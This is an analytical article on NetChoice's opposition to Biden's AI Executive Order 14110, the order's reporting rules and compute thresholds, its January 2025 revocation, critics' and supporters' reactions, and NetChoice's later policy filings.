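# NetChoice's praise for the January 2025 revocation of Executive Order 14110

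## What Biden's AI order required and why NetChoice opposed it, 2023–2024

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government on their training and safety tests, and it assigned AI tasks to dozens of agencies and officials. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses in Washington, D.C., opposed the order from the day Biden signed it, and praised President Donald Trump for revoking it on 20 January 2025.

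NetChoice was founded in 2001. Its *About Us* page gives its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression" and credits light-touch regulation for the internet's success. Much of its work is challenging state social media laws in court. In October 2023 its members included Amazon, Google and Meta, along with TikTok, which left the following May. A January 2026 membership list includes Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Netflix, PayPal, X and Waymo, the self-driving-car company that shares a parent with Google. Szabo (2024), then NetChoice's general counsel, cautioned in a footnote to congressional testimony that the views in it "do not necessarily represent the views of every NetChoice member company".

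An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies on how to use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already granted. It cannot create new powers over private companies or spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and a later president can revoke it without asking Congress. Biden's order included the usual clauses acknowledging its legal limits. It only "encouraged" independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act because its definition of "agency" excluded them. Any duty the order placed on a private company needed a basis in statute, and much of the dispute over the order was about whether that basis existed.

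### Duties for companies and tasks for agencies

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) contains the main duty for companies. Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that were good, or could easily become good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Models met this definition even if they had safeguards for users.

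Such a company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from attack. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights, or trained parameters, and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior or find flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, the company had to share results only from those it had already run. Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

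Biden cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defense, as his authority. He also set provisional thresholds and told the Commerce Department to update them. The department proposed updates in September 2024.

| What triggers a report | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
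| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Holding a computing cluster | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center, with links over 100 Gbit/s | Capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, with links over 300 Gbit/s |

Two other provisions would have applied to companies only after more rulemaking. Biden told the Commerce Department to use a separate emergency-powers statute to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. He also wanted agencies to make AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory "through regulatory or other appropriate action".

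Almost everything else in the order assigned tasks to the government. Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, ran AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) counted 136 deliverables, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. The order was just under 20,000 words long, making it the third-longest executive order in American history, behind two versions of the manual for courts-martial.

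The order required NIST to write safety guidelines and the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear or biological threats. Other agencies had to speed up visas for AI specialists, start a pilot program of shared computing for researchers, publish advice for employers, and appoint chief AI officers. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, classifies the order as one that "primarily applies to the government, rather than the private sector". Some of the documents that agencies wrote in response remained after the order was revoked.

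### How far the reporting requirement got

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, so the requirement did take effect, at least as a single round of questions. The bureau then proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, that would have required companies to notify it every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would have replied with questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop filing. The bureau promised to treat the answers as confidential.

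The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the paperwork to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split evenly among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau wrote that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, though Commerce could raise them.

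A rough calculation bears the bureau out. The usual estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or piece of a word. The 6 comes from counting about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure works backward to adjust the parameters. The proposed rule used the same convention, counting one multiply-and-add as two operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and which was among the largest openly available models of that year, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

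6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Meta's training run used 38% of the 10²⁶ operations that would have triggered reporting, so Meta could have trained the same model on two and a half times as much text without having to report the run. The cluster threshold was similarly high. A cluster at that limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in under twelve days.

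The quarterly reporting system was still a proposal in the 15 November copy summarized in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked the underlying order about two months later.

### NetChoice's objections

NetChoice responded within hours of the signing with *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, in which Szabo called the order "a back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy" that used worries about AI as an excuse to expand presidential power. Szabo argued that many regulations already governed AI and that Biden had added to them instead of examining how they applied.

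Szabo expanded on the point about existing law at a House subcommittee hearing on deepfakes in March 2024, arguing that AI in healthcare already had to comply with medical privacy law and Food and Drug Administration rules, AI in lending with credit statutes, and AI in hiring and housing with civil rights law. The FTC could pursue any deceptive use. Szabo's main example was a set of robocalls that imitated Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. A security firm traced the audio to one company's software, that company suspended the account responsible, and investigators could use election, robocall and fraud statutes. Szabo conceded some gaps in the law, chiefly on sexual deepfakes, and offered Congress two draft bills to close them. In March 2026, NetChoice (2026) made the same argument to Connecticut legislators, saying that the state's consumer protection and privacy statutes already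 addressed AI risks.

The complaint misdescribes Biden's order, in which applying existing law to AI is one of the main themes. Biden wrote that new technology "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations", told the attorney general to support enforcement of existing civil rights law in cases involving AI, and encouraged independent regulators to clarify where their existing rules applied. The reporting requirement was new, but Szabo's list of statutes does not help the argument against it, because those laws deal with particular uses of AI and with harm to particular people. The government would not learn through them that a company was about to train a model of unprecedented size, or that its own testers had found the model useful for designing a pathogen. One can argue that the government doesn't need to know such things, but that is different from arguing that the law already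 covered them.

The objection about presidential power is stronger. In *Biden’s AI Red Tape Wishlist Gets Congressional Oversight*, a statement NetChoice issued before a House hearing on the order, Szabo urged Congress to scrutinize Biden's approach. In the March testimony, he called the order unconstitutional. He argued that only Congress could make such rules and that the order violated the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's principle that the executive needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. He did not discuss the Defense Production Act.

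Nine days later, Chilson argued before the same subcommittee that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get things produced. The testimony was Chilson's own, and NetChoice's statements do not go into this detail. Presidents typically use the act to give government contracts priority in manufacturing or to pay for extra capacity. Chilson said Section 4.2 of the order would produce only "reams of filings", many of them from companies that might have no contract with the government. Chilson also saw no emergency to justify using an emergency power, since AI had been developing for decades and the United States was ahead. Chilson added that, with dozens of AI bills before Congress, a president could not settle the matter first by referring generally to a Korean War-era law.

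In the proposed rule that September, Commerce cited section 705, the provision Chilson had guessed was the relevant one. That section lets the president demand information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The bureau reasoned that weapons makers and cybersecurity firms were building AI into their products, so the government had to know which models existed, how reliable they were, and what an adversary might do with them.

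The language Commerce quoted rebuts part of Chilson's case, because it expressly covers gathering information and does not require an emergency. Commerce's argument is less convincing on duration. A study of an industry normally ends, but these quarterly reports had no end date for a company that kept training large models, which looks much like supervision. The order was revoked before this question was settled.

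Szabo's broader constitutional charge is harder to defend. A paperwork requirement for at most 15 companies doesn't seem to raise a question of vast economic significance. The order as a whole was vast, but most of it directed agencies to study things, give advice or use powers they already had, and Chilson accepted that a president may do that.

Finally, NetChoice claimed that the order would keep new companies out of the market. Szabo told the House subcommittee that it would end up "consolidating power in the hands of a few large tech giants". But a newcomer would have had to use more than two and a half times the computing power behind Meta's largest Llama model before it had to report a general-purpose model to the government. Biden had also told agencies to promote competition in AI, stop dominant firms from disadvantaging rivals, and steer small-business funding toward AI.

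The exception is the biological threshold, which was a thousand times lower. By the same formula, a model with 20 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 830 billion tokens, which a well-funded startup could manage. The order could also have hurt small firms less directly, as Chilson explained better than NetChoice did. It defined AI broadly enough to cover search engines, insurance models and much ordinary software. Guidance for these would have been formally voluntary, but the FTC often uses published best practices to judge whether a company acted unfairly, and courts might do the same in negligence cases. Large companies can handle this uncertainty more easily than small ones. The order lasted less than fifteen months, so how much uncertainty it would have caused is a guess.

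The order offers very little support for Szabo's most alarming claim, that any investment in AI was now at risk of "being shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats". Section 4.2 did not require models to be licensed or to pass a test, and it gave no official the power to halt a training run or a release. The order came closest when it directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Acting on those recommendations would have required further legal authority.

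### The members' other associations

If the order did favor a few large companies, NetChoice's biggest members stood to gain from the policy their association was attacking. Those companies' own position was unclear. On the day of the signing, Axios pointed out that Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order. TechNet praised the order, which its president, Linda Moore, said would "strengthen America's AI leadership". *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a lobbying dossier from the campaign group Tech Oversight, lists all three companies as TechNet members as of January 2022. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told reporters only that the company was reviewing the order and was confident its existing practices would fit.

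## The revocation of January 2025, NetChoice's praise and the critics' case

Trump revoked Biden's AI order with one line in a long list. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which became Executive Order 14148, the AI order is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump later gave the total as 78 orders and memoranda. The opening section of Order 14148 discusses diversity programs, the border and climate policy but does not mention AI.

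The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, saying it hindered innovation, as Shepardson noted in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). On 23 January, when Trump signed a new AI policy, Executive Order 14179, the administration added that Biden's order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, as O'Brien and Parvini reported in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (2025).

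### What stopped and what stayed

The reporting requirement ended on 20 January. Trump also froze unfinished regulations across the government that day, which put on hold the Commerce Department's proposed rules on quarterly reporting and on cloud providers' foreign customers. Agencies stopped work on other projects begun under Biden's order, according to Eric Gastfriend, executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy nonprofit.

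The revocation removed Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department but did not change the Defense Production Act. Order 14148 has the usual clause preserving powers Congress has given departments, so Trump or a later president could have tried to collect the same reports under the act.

The revocation also did not cancel the many actions agencies had already taken under the order. Trump told two White House policy directors to review those actions and "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate, and they remained in effect until that happened. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the Biden administration had reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals under the order, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025. The table shows where the main items stood in late January, based mostly on Americans for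 Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*.

| Item | Position in late January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reporting requirement for the largest models | Ended |
| Proposed rules on quarterly reports and foreign cloud customers | On hold pending review |
| Finished documents, such as NIST's profile of generative AI risks | Still available |
| White House budget office memos on agencies' use of AI | Still in place, with a revision due within 60 days |
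| AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests advanced models | Still operating, under the department's own authority |
| Pilot program of shared computing for researchers | Likely to continue for existing projects until January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14141 on data centers and power for AI | Not revoked |

In The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth wrote that it was unclear whether the revocation affected final regulations based partly on Biden's order, such as a health department rule on algorithm transparency.

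Several observers considered the revocation largely symbolic. The law firm Mintz (2025) called it "to some degree a symbolic first move". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, it had "little" substantive impact because agencies had essentially completed the order's tasks. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, made the same point in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*: "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded."

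That description fits the one-off tasks but not the reporting requirement, which would have been useful mostly in later years, because hardly any model had yet reached the threshold. Finished documents could also disappear. Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's director of policy, noted in *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that by October 2025 the Labor Department's principles on AI and workers were no longer on its website. He called the revocation "a welcome development" but complained that the status of many policies left over from the order was still unclear, and he listed more than two dozen of the order's tasks for review. So NetChoice, too, thought that much of Biden's policy remained in place after the revocation.

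### NetChoice's statement

In its January press release, NetChoice praised the revocation together with Trump's orders on energy production and on federal censorship of online speech. It mentioned AI in two sentences, both times alongside energy. In the first, NetChoice described the energy orders and the end of Biden's AI "red tape wishlist", a phrase it had coined in 2023, as critical for America's technological leadership. In the second, Steve DelBianco, NetChoice's president and chief executive, said that by repealing "restrictive rules on energy production and AI development" Trump was "steering America to remain dominant in creating the best technology in the world".

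DelBianco did not explain the link between AI and energy, though an obvious one is that data centers need a great deal of electricity. Biden dealt with that problem in a separate order, Order 14141, which told the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal sites for AI data centers. On 14 January, in *Good Intentions, Bad Execution*, NetChoice had welcomed that order's aim but objected to its "politically-motivated mandates". Trump left the order in force. When reporters asked him about it on 21 January, he didn't seem familiar with it but said it sounded like something he would like.

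"Restrictive rules" is a poor description of what Trump had repealed. The only duty in force for developers was to report to the government, and it did not restrict what they could build or release. "Red tape" is closer, since it suggests paperwork. DelBianco named no provision of Order 14110, so readers of the release could not tell what companies had been required to do.

The claim about dominance is hard to test. DelBianco said America would "remain" dominant, which implies that it had kept its lead during the nearly fifteen months the order was in force. One can still argue that the damage would have come later, as Hedger did in a June 2026 statement on a newer Trump order. NetChoice quoted him as saying that Biden's order "would have" slowed AI innovation to the speed of the federal bureaucracy. This version is more plausible, because the quarterly reporting rule was never finalized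 and the Commerce Department expected more companies to cross its thresholds over time. It is also a forecast, and neither DelBianco nor Hedger estimated the delay.

NetChoice proposed nothing to replace the safety reports. One would not expect a detailed plan in a short celebratory release, but NetChoice did use it to request legislation on speech, and made no equivalent request on AI. Robert Winterton, its vice president of public affairs, urged Congress to pass the Protecting Speech from Government Interference Act so that no later president could "coerce social media sites to suppress lawful American speech".

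The release also left out NetChoice's best argument from 2023 and 2024, that Biden had exceeded the powers of the presidency. That argument would have been awkward to make alongside praise for Trump's energy policy, because one of the energy orders, according to Quartz, declared a national emergency and let agencies use "any lawful emergency authorities available to them" to speed up production. NetChoice could have answered that using emergency powers to loosen rules is different from using them to impose duties on companies, but it did not address the question.

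### Praise from other supporters

In a post quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, called Biden's order a "classic case of government overreach" and said the revocation preserved "the proper limits of presidential emergency powers". Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, welcomed the revocation because he thought that most problems in AI required faster innovation and that "AI doomers & decels" (people who fear AI or want to slow it down) had been behind the order.

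The Washington Times reported this praise alongside news from China, where the AI company DeepSeek had released a model on inauguration day that it described as "on par" with OpenAI's technology. DeepSeek's progress is a good reason to worry about America's lead, but it is weaker evidence against Biden's order because it does not show that a few companies' reports to the Commerce Department slowed American research.

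Others welcomed the revocation but wanted to keep some of what the order did. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Washington Examiner (*Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order*, 2025) that the order had created a "litany of vague and burdensome" rules. Hammond still considered "some basic monitoring and oversight capacity for the top AI labs" essential for national security. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale, found the order too long but said there were parts "that we strongly agree with", and declined to name a harmful one. In a letter to Trump and congressional leaders on 21 January (Axios, 2025), Wang asked for testing of the most advanced models. Wang also wanted agencies to do much of what Biden had told them to do, which was to work out where existing regulations applied and where they needed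 new ones.

### What the government could no longer see

Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), responded on the day of the revocation in the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*. She asked whether it was too much to expect developers to be open about their safety tests, and condemned "a politically-motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". Nicole Gill of the campaign group Accountable Tech (2025) warned that developers would "no longer be required to test or report" the security threats their models posed.

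Gill was right about reporting, but the order had only required companies to share test results and had not clearly required them to run tests. Revoking it was still a real loss, because no federal order now required a company to tell the government if it found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2025), disputed the supporters' main argument on 31 January, saying there was "no evidence that basic transparency, reporting, and risk acknowledgement" had held AI back. The Commerce Department's low estimate of the paperwork involved supports this claim, but it weakens another common criticism, that the revocation rewarded the technology industry. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the revocation "a giant handout to Trump's new techbro friends" in the group's *Trump Revokes Biden’s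 EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, and Nelson called it "payback to Silicon Valley billionaires". If the reports took little work, companies gained little from no longer having to write them, though they may have gained more from avoiding any rules that might have followed. These critics were answering Trump and the technology executives around him, and none of them mentioned NetChoice.

Supporters of the revocation made two arguments that bear on the loss of reporting. Americans for Prosperity argued that even a useful report needs a proper legal basis, and that an emergency-powers statute was the wrong one. This argument does not dispute that the government lost information, and it leaves Congress free to require the same reports by law. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought the government was better off without the reports. He told the Washington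 Examiner that Biden's system had given agencies closed-door access to powerful models and let them pressure developers into "fixes" before release, which he called an attempt to "encode censorship into AI". He cited Google's Gemini, which had produced racially diverse images of Nazis, but named no agency that had asked Google for this. Private reporting does create an opportunity for pressure, though, and because the exchanges were confidential, the public had little way to check whether any occurred. Confidentiality also meant that critics could not point to a danger that the reports had uncovered.

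The government kept some access to new models. The AI Safety Institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*, and it stayed open. The institute was also popular with industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation had helped lead a coalition of more than 45 organizations, including NetChoice members Amazon and Meta, that wanted Congress to establish the institute permanently in law. This may be why Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the main nonprofits working on AI safety policy in Washington, responded so mildly to the revocation. In MacKenzie's *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order*, Gastfriend said there was still "a strong foundation" for Trump to build on.

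Testing agreements are voluntary, however, so they could not replace the reporting requirement for a company that declined to sign. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former OSTP official, expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause safety measures. He told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that technology companies had long argued they could adopt good practices voluntarily, and that "a live experiment" was now testing that claim.

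On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on sharing advanced models with the government before release. That day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, criticized the administration for having to redo "something it hastily dismantled in its first year" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026). He was only partly right to trace collaborative testing before release to Biden's order. That order required companies to report, but the collaborative testing took place at the AI Safety Institute, which the revocation did not close.

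### Discrimination and other harms

Gill also objected that the order had protected Americans from AI fraud, from discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and from unsafe tools in healthcare, and said, "With this order gone, these protections disappear." Nelson told the Associated Press that Trump was showing less support for privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. In December 2025, Human Rights Watch wrote in *Trump Administration Takes Aim at AI Accountability Laws* (2025) that the administration had "ripped up previous federal policies governing discriminatory AI".

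NetChoice's usual answer was that civil rights law already forbids biased decisions, whatever technology a company uses. Hedger gave this answer to OSTP in March 2025 and repeated it that October. Hedger was not replying to Gill, but the point counts against Gill's wording. If a landlord could not lawfully use a discriminatory screening tool before the revocation, the revocation did not change that. For private companies, Biden's order had itself relied mostly on such laws.

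Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation added that companies have their own reasons to fix biased products, because releasing one is embarrassing. But he also thought federal standards would help them do it "more effectively for less money", which is an argument for some of the guidance that Hedger wanted reviewed.

The critics' case is stronger on the government's own use of AI. Under the budget office's 2024 policy, federal agencies had to show that their AI tools were not harming the public, or stop using them. Civil rights law usually acts after a person suffers harm, suspects the cause and brings a complaint. Someone wrongly refused a benefit may never learn that software played a part, so a check in advance catches cases that lawsuits miss. O'Brien and Parvini cited face recognition technology linked to wrongful arrests of Black men. The revocation removed the order behind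 the policy but left the policy in place, and three days later Trump told the budget office to rewrite it. Nelson said then that in 60 days "we'll know which Americans' rights and safety" the administration thought worth protecting.

### The states

With no federal AI law and Biden's order revoked, some observers expected state legislatures to do more. The law firm DLA Piper's *White House AI Executive Order sets its sights on free-market innovation* (2025) carried the subheading "Increased state-level regulation potentially on the horizon". Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) noted on 21 January that California had already passed several bills on generative AI, and that Colorado and Illinois had passed laws against algorithmic discrimination in hiring. The states passed these measures while Biden's order was in force. Since the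 order had not stopped them from legislating, its revocation could at most have given them another reason to.

Civil rights and labor groups later relied on that reason. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, published a "worker-centered" AI agenda in October 2025, which Axios reported in *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). One of its principles was that lawmakers should protect states' authority to regulate AI, though the agenda was not a response to the revocation. Two months later, Trump issued an order against state AI laws. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*, Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, objected to overriding local rules "while there are no federal safeguards to speak of".

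In the October comments, Hedger instead argued that Biden's leftover policies, even dormant ones, invited "replication by state and foreign governments", and that fifty sets of state rules would create "impossible compliance burdens". On this view, removing the rest of Biden's policies would leave states with less to copy, whereas Wiley's argument implies that states have to do more when the federal government does less. Both wanted Congress to act, but Wiley wanted strong federal protections and Hedger wanted a "light-touch national framework".

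## What NetChoice asked for after the revocation, and what it got

Trump revoked Biden's order before he had a replacement policy. On 23 January 2025 he signed the beginnings of one, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

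In the rest of the order, Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and identify whatever might get in the way of the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as the law allowed. Trump wanted the review to start "immediately" but set no date for finishing it and did not ask anyone to publish the results. That may be why NetChoice was still asking about leftover actions nine months later.

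The administration has been inconsistent about which order revoked Biden's. Trump revoked Order 14110 in Order 14148, three days before he issued Order 14179, which refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". But the White House's fact sheet for Order 14179, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), says that Order 14179 "revokes the Biden AI Executive Order". The editorial notes to the US Code, which CustomsMobile reproduces, credit Order 14148. So does the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which invited public comments on OSTP's behalf. The fact sheet's mistake has no legal effect, but Trump repeated it in an order in December 2025.

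### The March 2025 filing

NetChoice submitted its comments on 14 March, a day before the deadline. In *Comment for the Record*, Hedger (2025) was gloomier than DelBianco, who had spoken in January of America remaining dominant. Hedger called America's lead "tenuous" and agreed with Trump that Chinese competition had created "an emergency", but thought the country needed only changes "at the margins", guided by two principles.

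Hedger took the definition of "permissionless innovation" from a 2016 paper by Adam Thierer and Michael Wilt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Under that definition, governments should allow new technologies unless someone can make "a compelling case" that they will do serious harm, and should deal with other problems if they appear. "Regulatory humility" means that regulators should not try to predict every misuse, and that any rules they write should be narrow, gradual and specific to a sector. As an example, Hedger wrote that the car industry as we know it would probably not exist if the Ford Model T had been subject to all of today's car regulations.

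Permissionless innovation makes an exception for serious harm. Biden's reporting requirement could have supplied evidence of such harm without stopping anyone from experimenting, so one can accept the principle and still want the reports. The Model T comparison works best for harms that grow slowly enough for lawmakers to respond, and is less reassuring about an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen.

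Hedger made six requests, and none concerned what was left of Order 14110. Two were about AI policy, to replace Order 14141 and to rely on existing law. The other four, on antitrust, mergers, privacy and tax, were about the wider business interests of NetChoice's members. NetChoice had objected to the merger changes in 2023, and the link to its model privacy bill dates from 2021. NetChoice used AI to make new arguments for things it already wanted, though some of those arguments were good.

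Biden's White House published Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), six days before he left office. It asked the Defense and Energy departments to each provide at least three sites to lease for advanced AI data centers, which were to be running by the end of 2027. NetChoice had liked the access to land and the faster permits. Hedger objected to the conditions, which he said included union-friendly wage rules, climate studies, clean-energy mandates and chip quotas that American suppliers probably could not meet. He called these aims "unrelated" to building data centers. His criticism is fair about wages but less so about electricity, because Biden's stated worry was that data centers would take clean power from other customers or increase grid emissions. Biden's definition of clean energy was also fairly broad, and included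 nuclear power and fossil-fuel plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

Hedger wanted the administration to settle with Google and reexamine other antitrust cases against large AI investors. His main example was the Google search case, in which Biden's Justice Department had proposed barring Google from owning stakes in rival AI products. That would have forced Google to give up a $3 billion investment in Anthropic. But Trump's Justice Department had already dropped this demand, as Hedger acknowledged, so his remaining complaint was about limits on building Google's AI into its other products. The competition argument for such limits is that if chatbots are the main threat to Google's search business, Google could weaken that threat by putting its own AI in front of everyone who searches. Hedger discussed what Google and its customers would lose from the limits, but didn't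 address the benefit to its rivals.

**Merger filings.** The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the government before large mergers. Hedger wrote that Biden's changes had more than quadrupled the paperwork and added $350 million in costs. He argued that this would hurt AI startups because investors are more willing to fund a startup if a larger company might buy it. To show NetChoice's opposition, he cited its September 2023 comments on a draft of the new form. The FTC narrowed that draft before adopting the final version in October 2024, so the figures may overstate the burden.

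On privacy, NetChoice asked for more federal regulation. Its model bill would require businesses holding data on more than 10,000 people to disclose data breaches and to let people see their data, have it deleted and opt out of its sale to third parties. The bill would also override state privacy laws and let companies show compliance by following approved industry guidelines. People in states without a privacy law would gain rights, but people in states with stricter laws could lose some.

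**Tax.** Full expensing lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it buys it. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on servers and pays the 21% federal corporate tax rate. With full expensing, it saves $210 million in tax at once. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it saves $42 million a year, and with future savings discounted at 8% a year, those payments are worth

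42 × (1 + 1/1.08 + 1/1.08² + 1/1.08³ + 1/1.08⁴) ≈ $181 million.

Full expensing is therefore worth about $29 million more to this company, or nearly 3% of what it spent. Tax policy affects how many data centers get built, so this request was connected to AI, but it would have helped any company that buys a lot of equipment.

Hedger repeated NetChoice's argument that current statutes already cover most harms from AI. He had support from a bipartisan House task force, which recommended in December 2024 that agencies use their existing powers to deal with AI in their own fields. The task force also wanted those agencies to have more resources and knowledge, which had been one aim of Biden's order.

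### The AI Action Plan

Trump released the plan on 23 July 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is more accurate than the January fact sheet, which said the order already imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control".

The plan recommended that agencies find and repeal rules that hindered AI, and that they limit AI funding for states whose regulations might make that funding less effective. It also recommended a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cautions that the key proposals "are just that — proposals". It also shows that Trump kept some of Biden's concerns. The plan called for the government to work with developers to test whether advanced models could help with weapons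 and cyberattacks, and for tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

NetChoice applauded the plan the same day. Hedger called the difference between the two administrations "effectively night and day" and said Biden's had done "everything it could to command and control" the AI sector. That exaggerates Biden's control over companies. Hedger was right that the administrations differed on deregulation, but they differed least on safety testing, which both presidents supported. NetChoice also welcomed the FTC review as a blow against the "radical progressive antitrust agenda". The passage on the review does not mention antitrust, and by October Hedger was complaining that the FTC and the Justice Department had continued many of Biden's cases.

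### The October 2025 filing

The plan recommended asking the public which federal rules were holding AI back. OSTP did so in September, and Hedger (2025) replied on 27 October in a second *Comment for the Record*. This time he raised the policies left over from Order 14110, which he thought created "costly uncertainty" even when nobody enforced them. He asked the administration to review them formally and, where appropriate, rescind and replace them.

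Hedger's clearest example was the Labor Department's principles on AI and workers, which the department had taken offline and he wanted formally withdrawn. He called the document well-intentioned but vague, and said its firmest passages mostly repeated existing law on discrimination, unions and wages. If so, it placed little extra burden on employers, who had to obey those laws anyway. But it was fair to ask whether the department still stood by its advice, and a formal withdrawal would have settled that.

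Hedger listed other tasks from the order, generally with their original deadlines, but did not say which of the resulting documents hindered anyone. Several were one-off reports. One task was to help companies protect their AI technology from theft, which NetChoice's members would presumably want. Others resembled parts of the Action Plan that Hedger had just praised. For example, he listed Biden's request for a report on AI and the labor market and an Energy Department project on testing tools. Trump's plan also called for new labor-market studies and for Energy Department investment in places to test AI.

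Two of Hedger's other examples came from outside Order 14110. The first was a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in September 2023, a month before the order. Hedger doubted that they were voluntary, given the government's power over the companies, and considered phrases such as "societal risks" impossibly vague. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, but they did not specify whose regulations, which he thought invited states and foreign governments to write some. He wanted the administration to "rescind and revise" the commitments, though he found many of the ideas in them sound.

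The second was NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide to managing risks from AI. Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law, according to NIST's roadmap for the framework. Under the Action Plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change, and Hedger urged OSTP to make sure this happened soon. CSET notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

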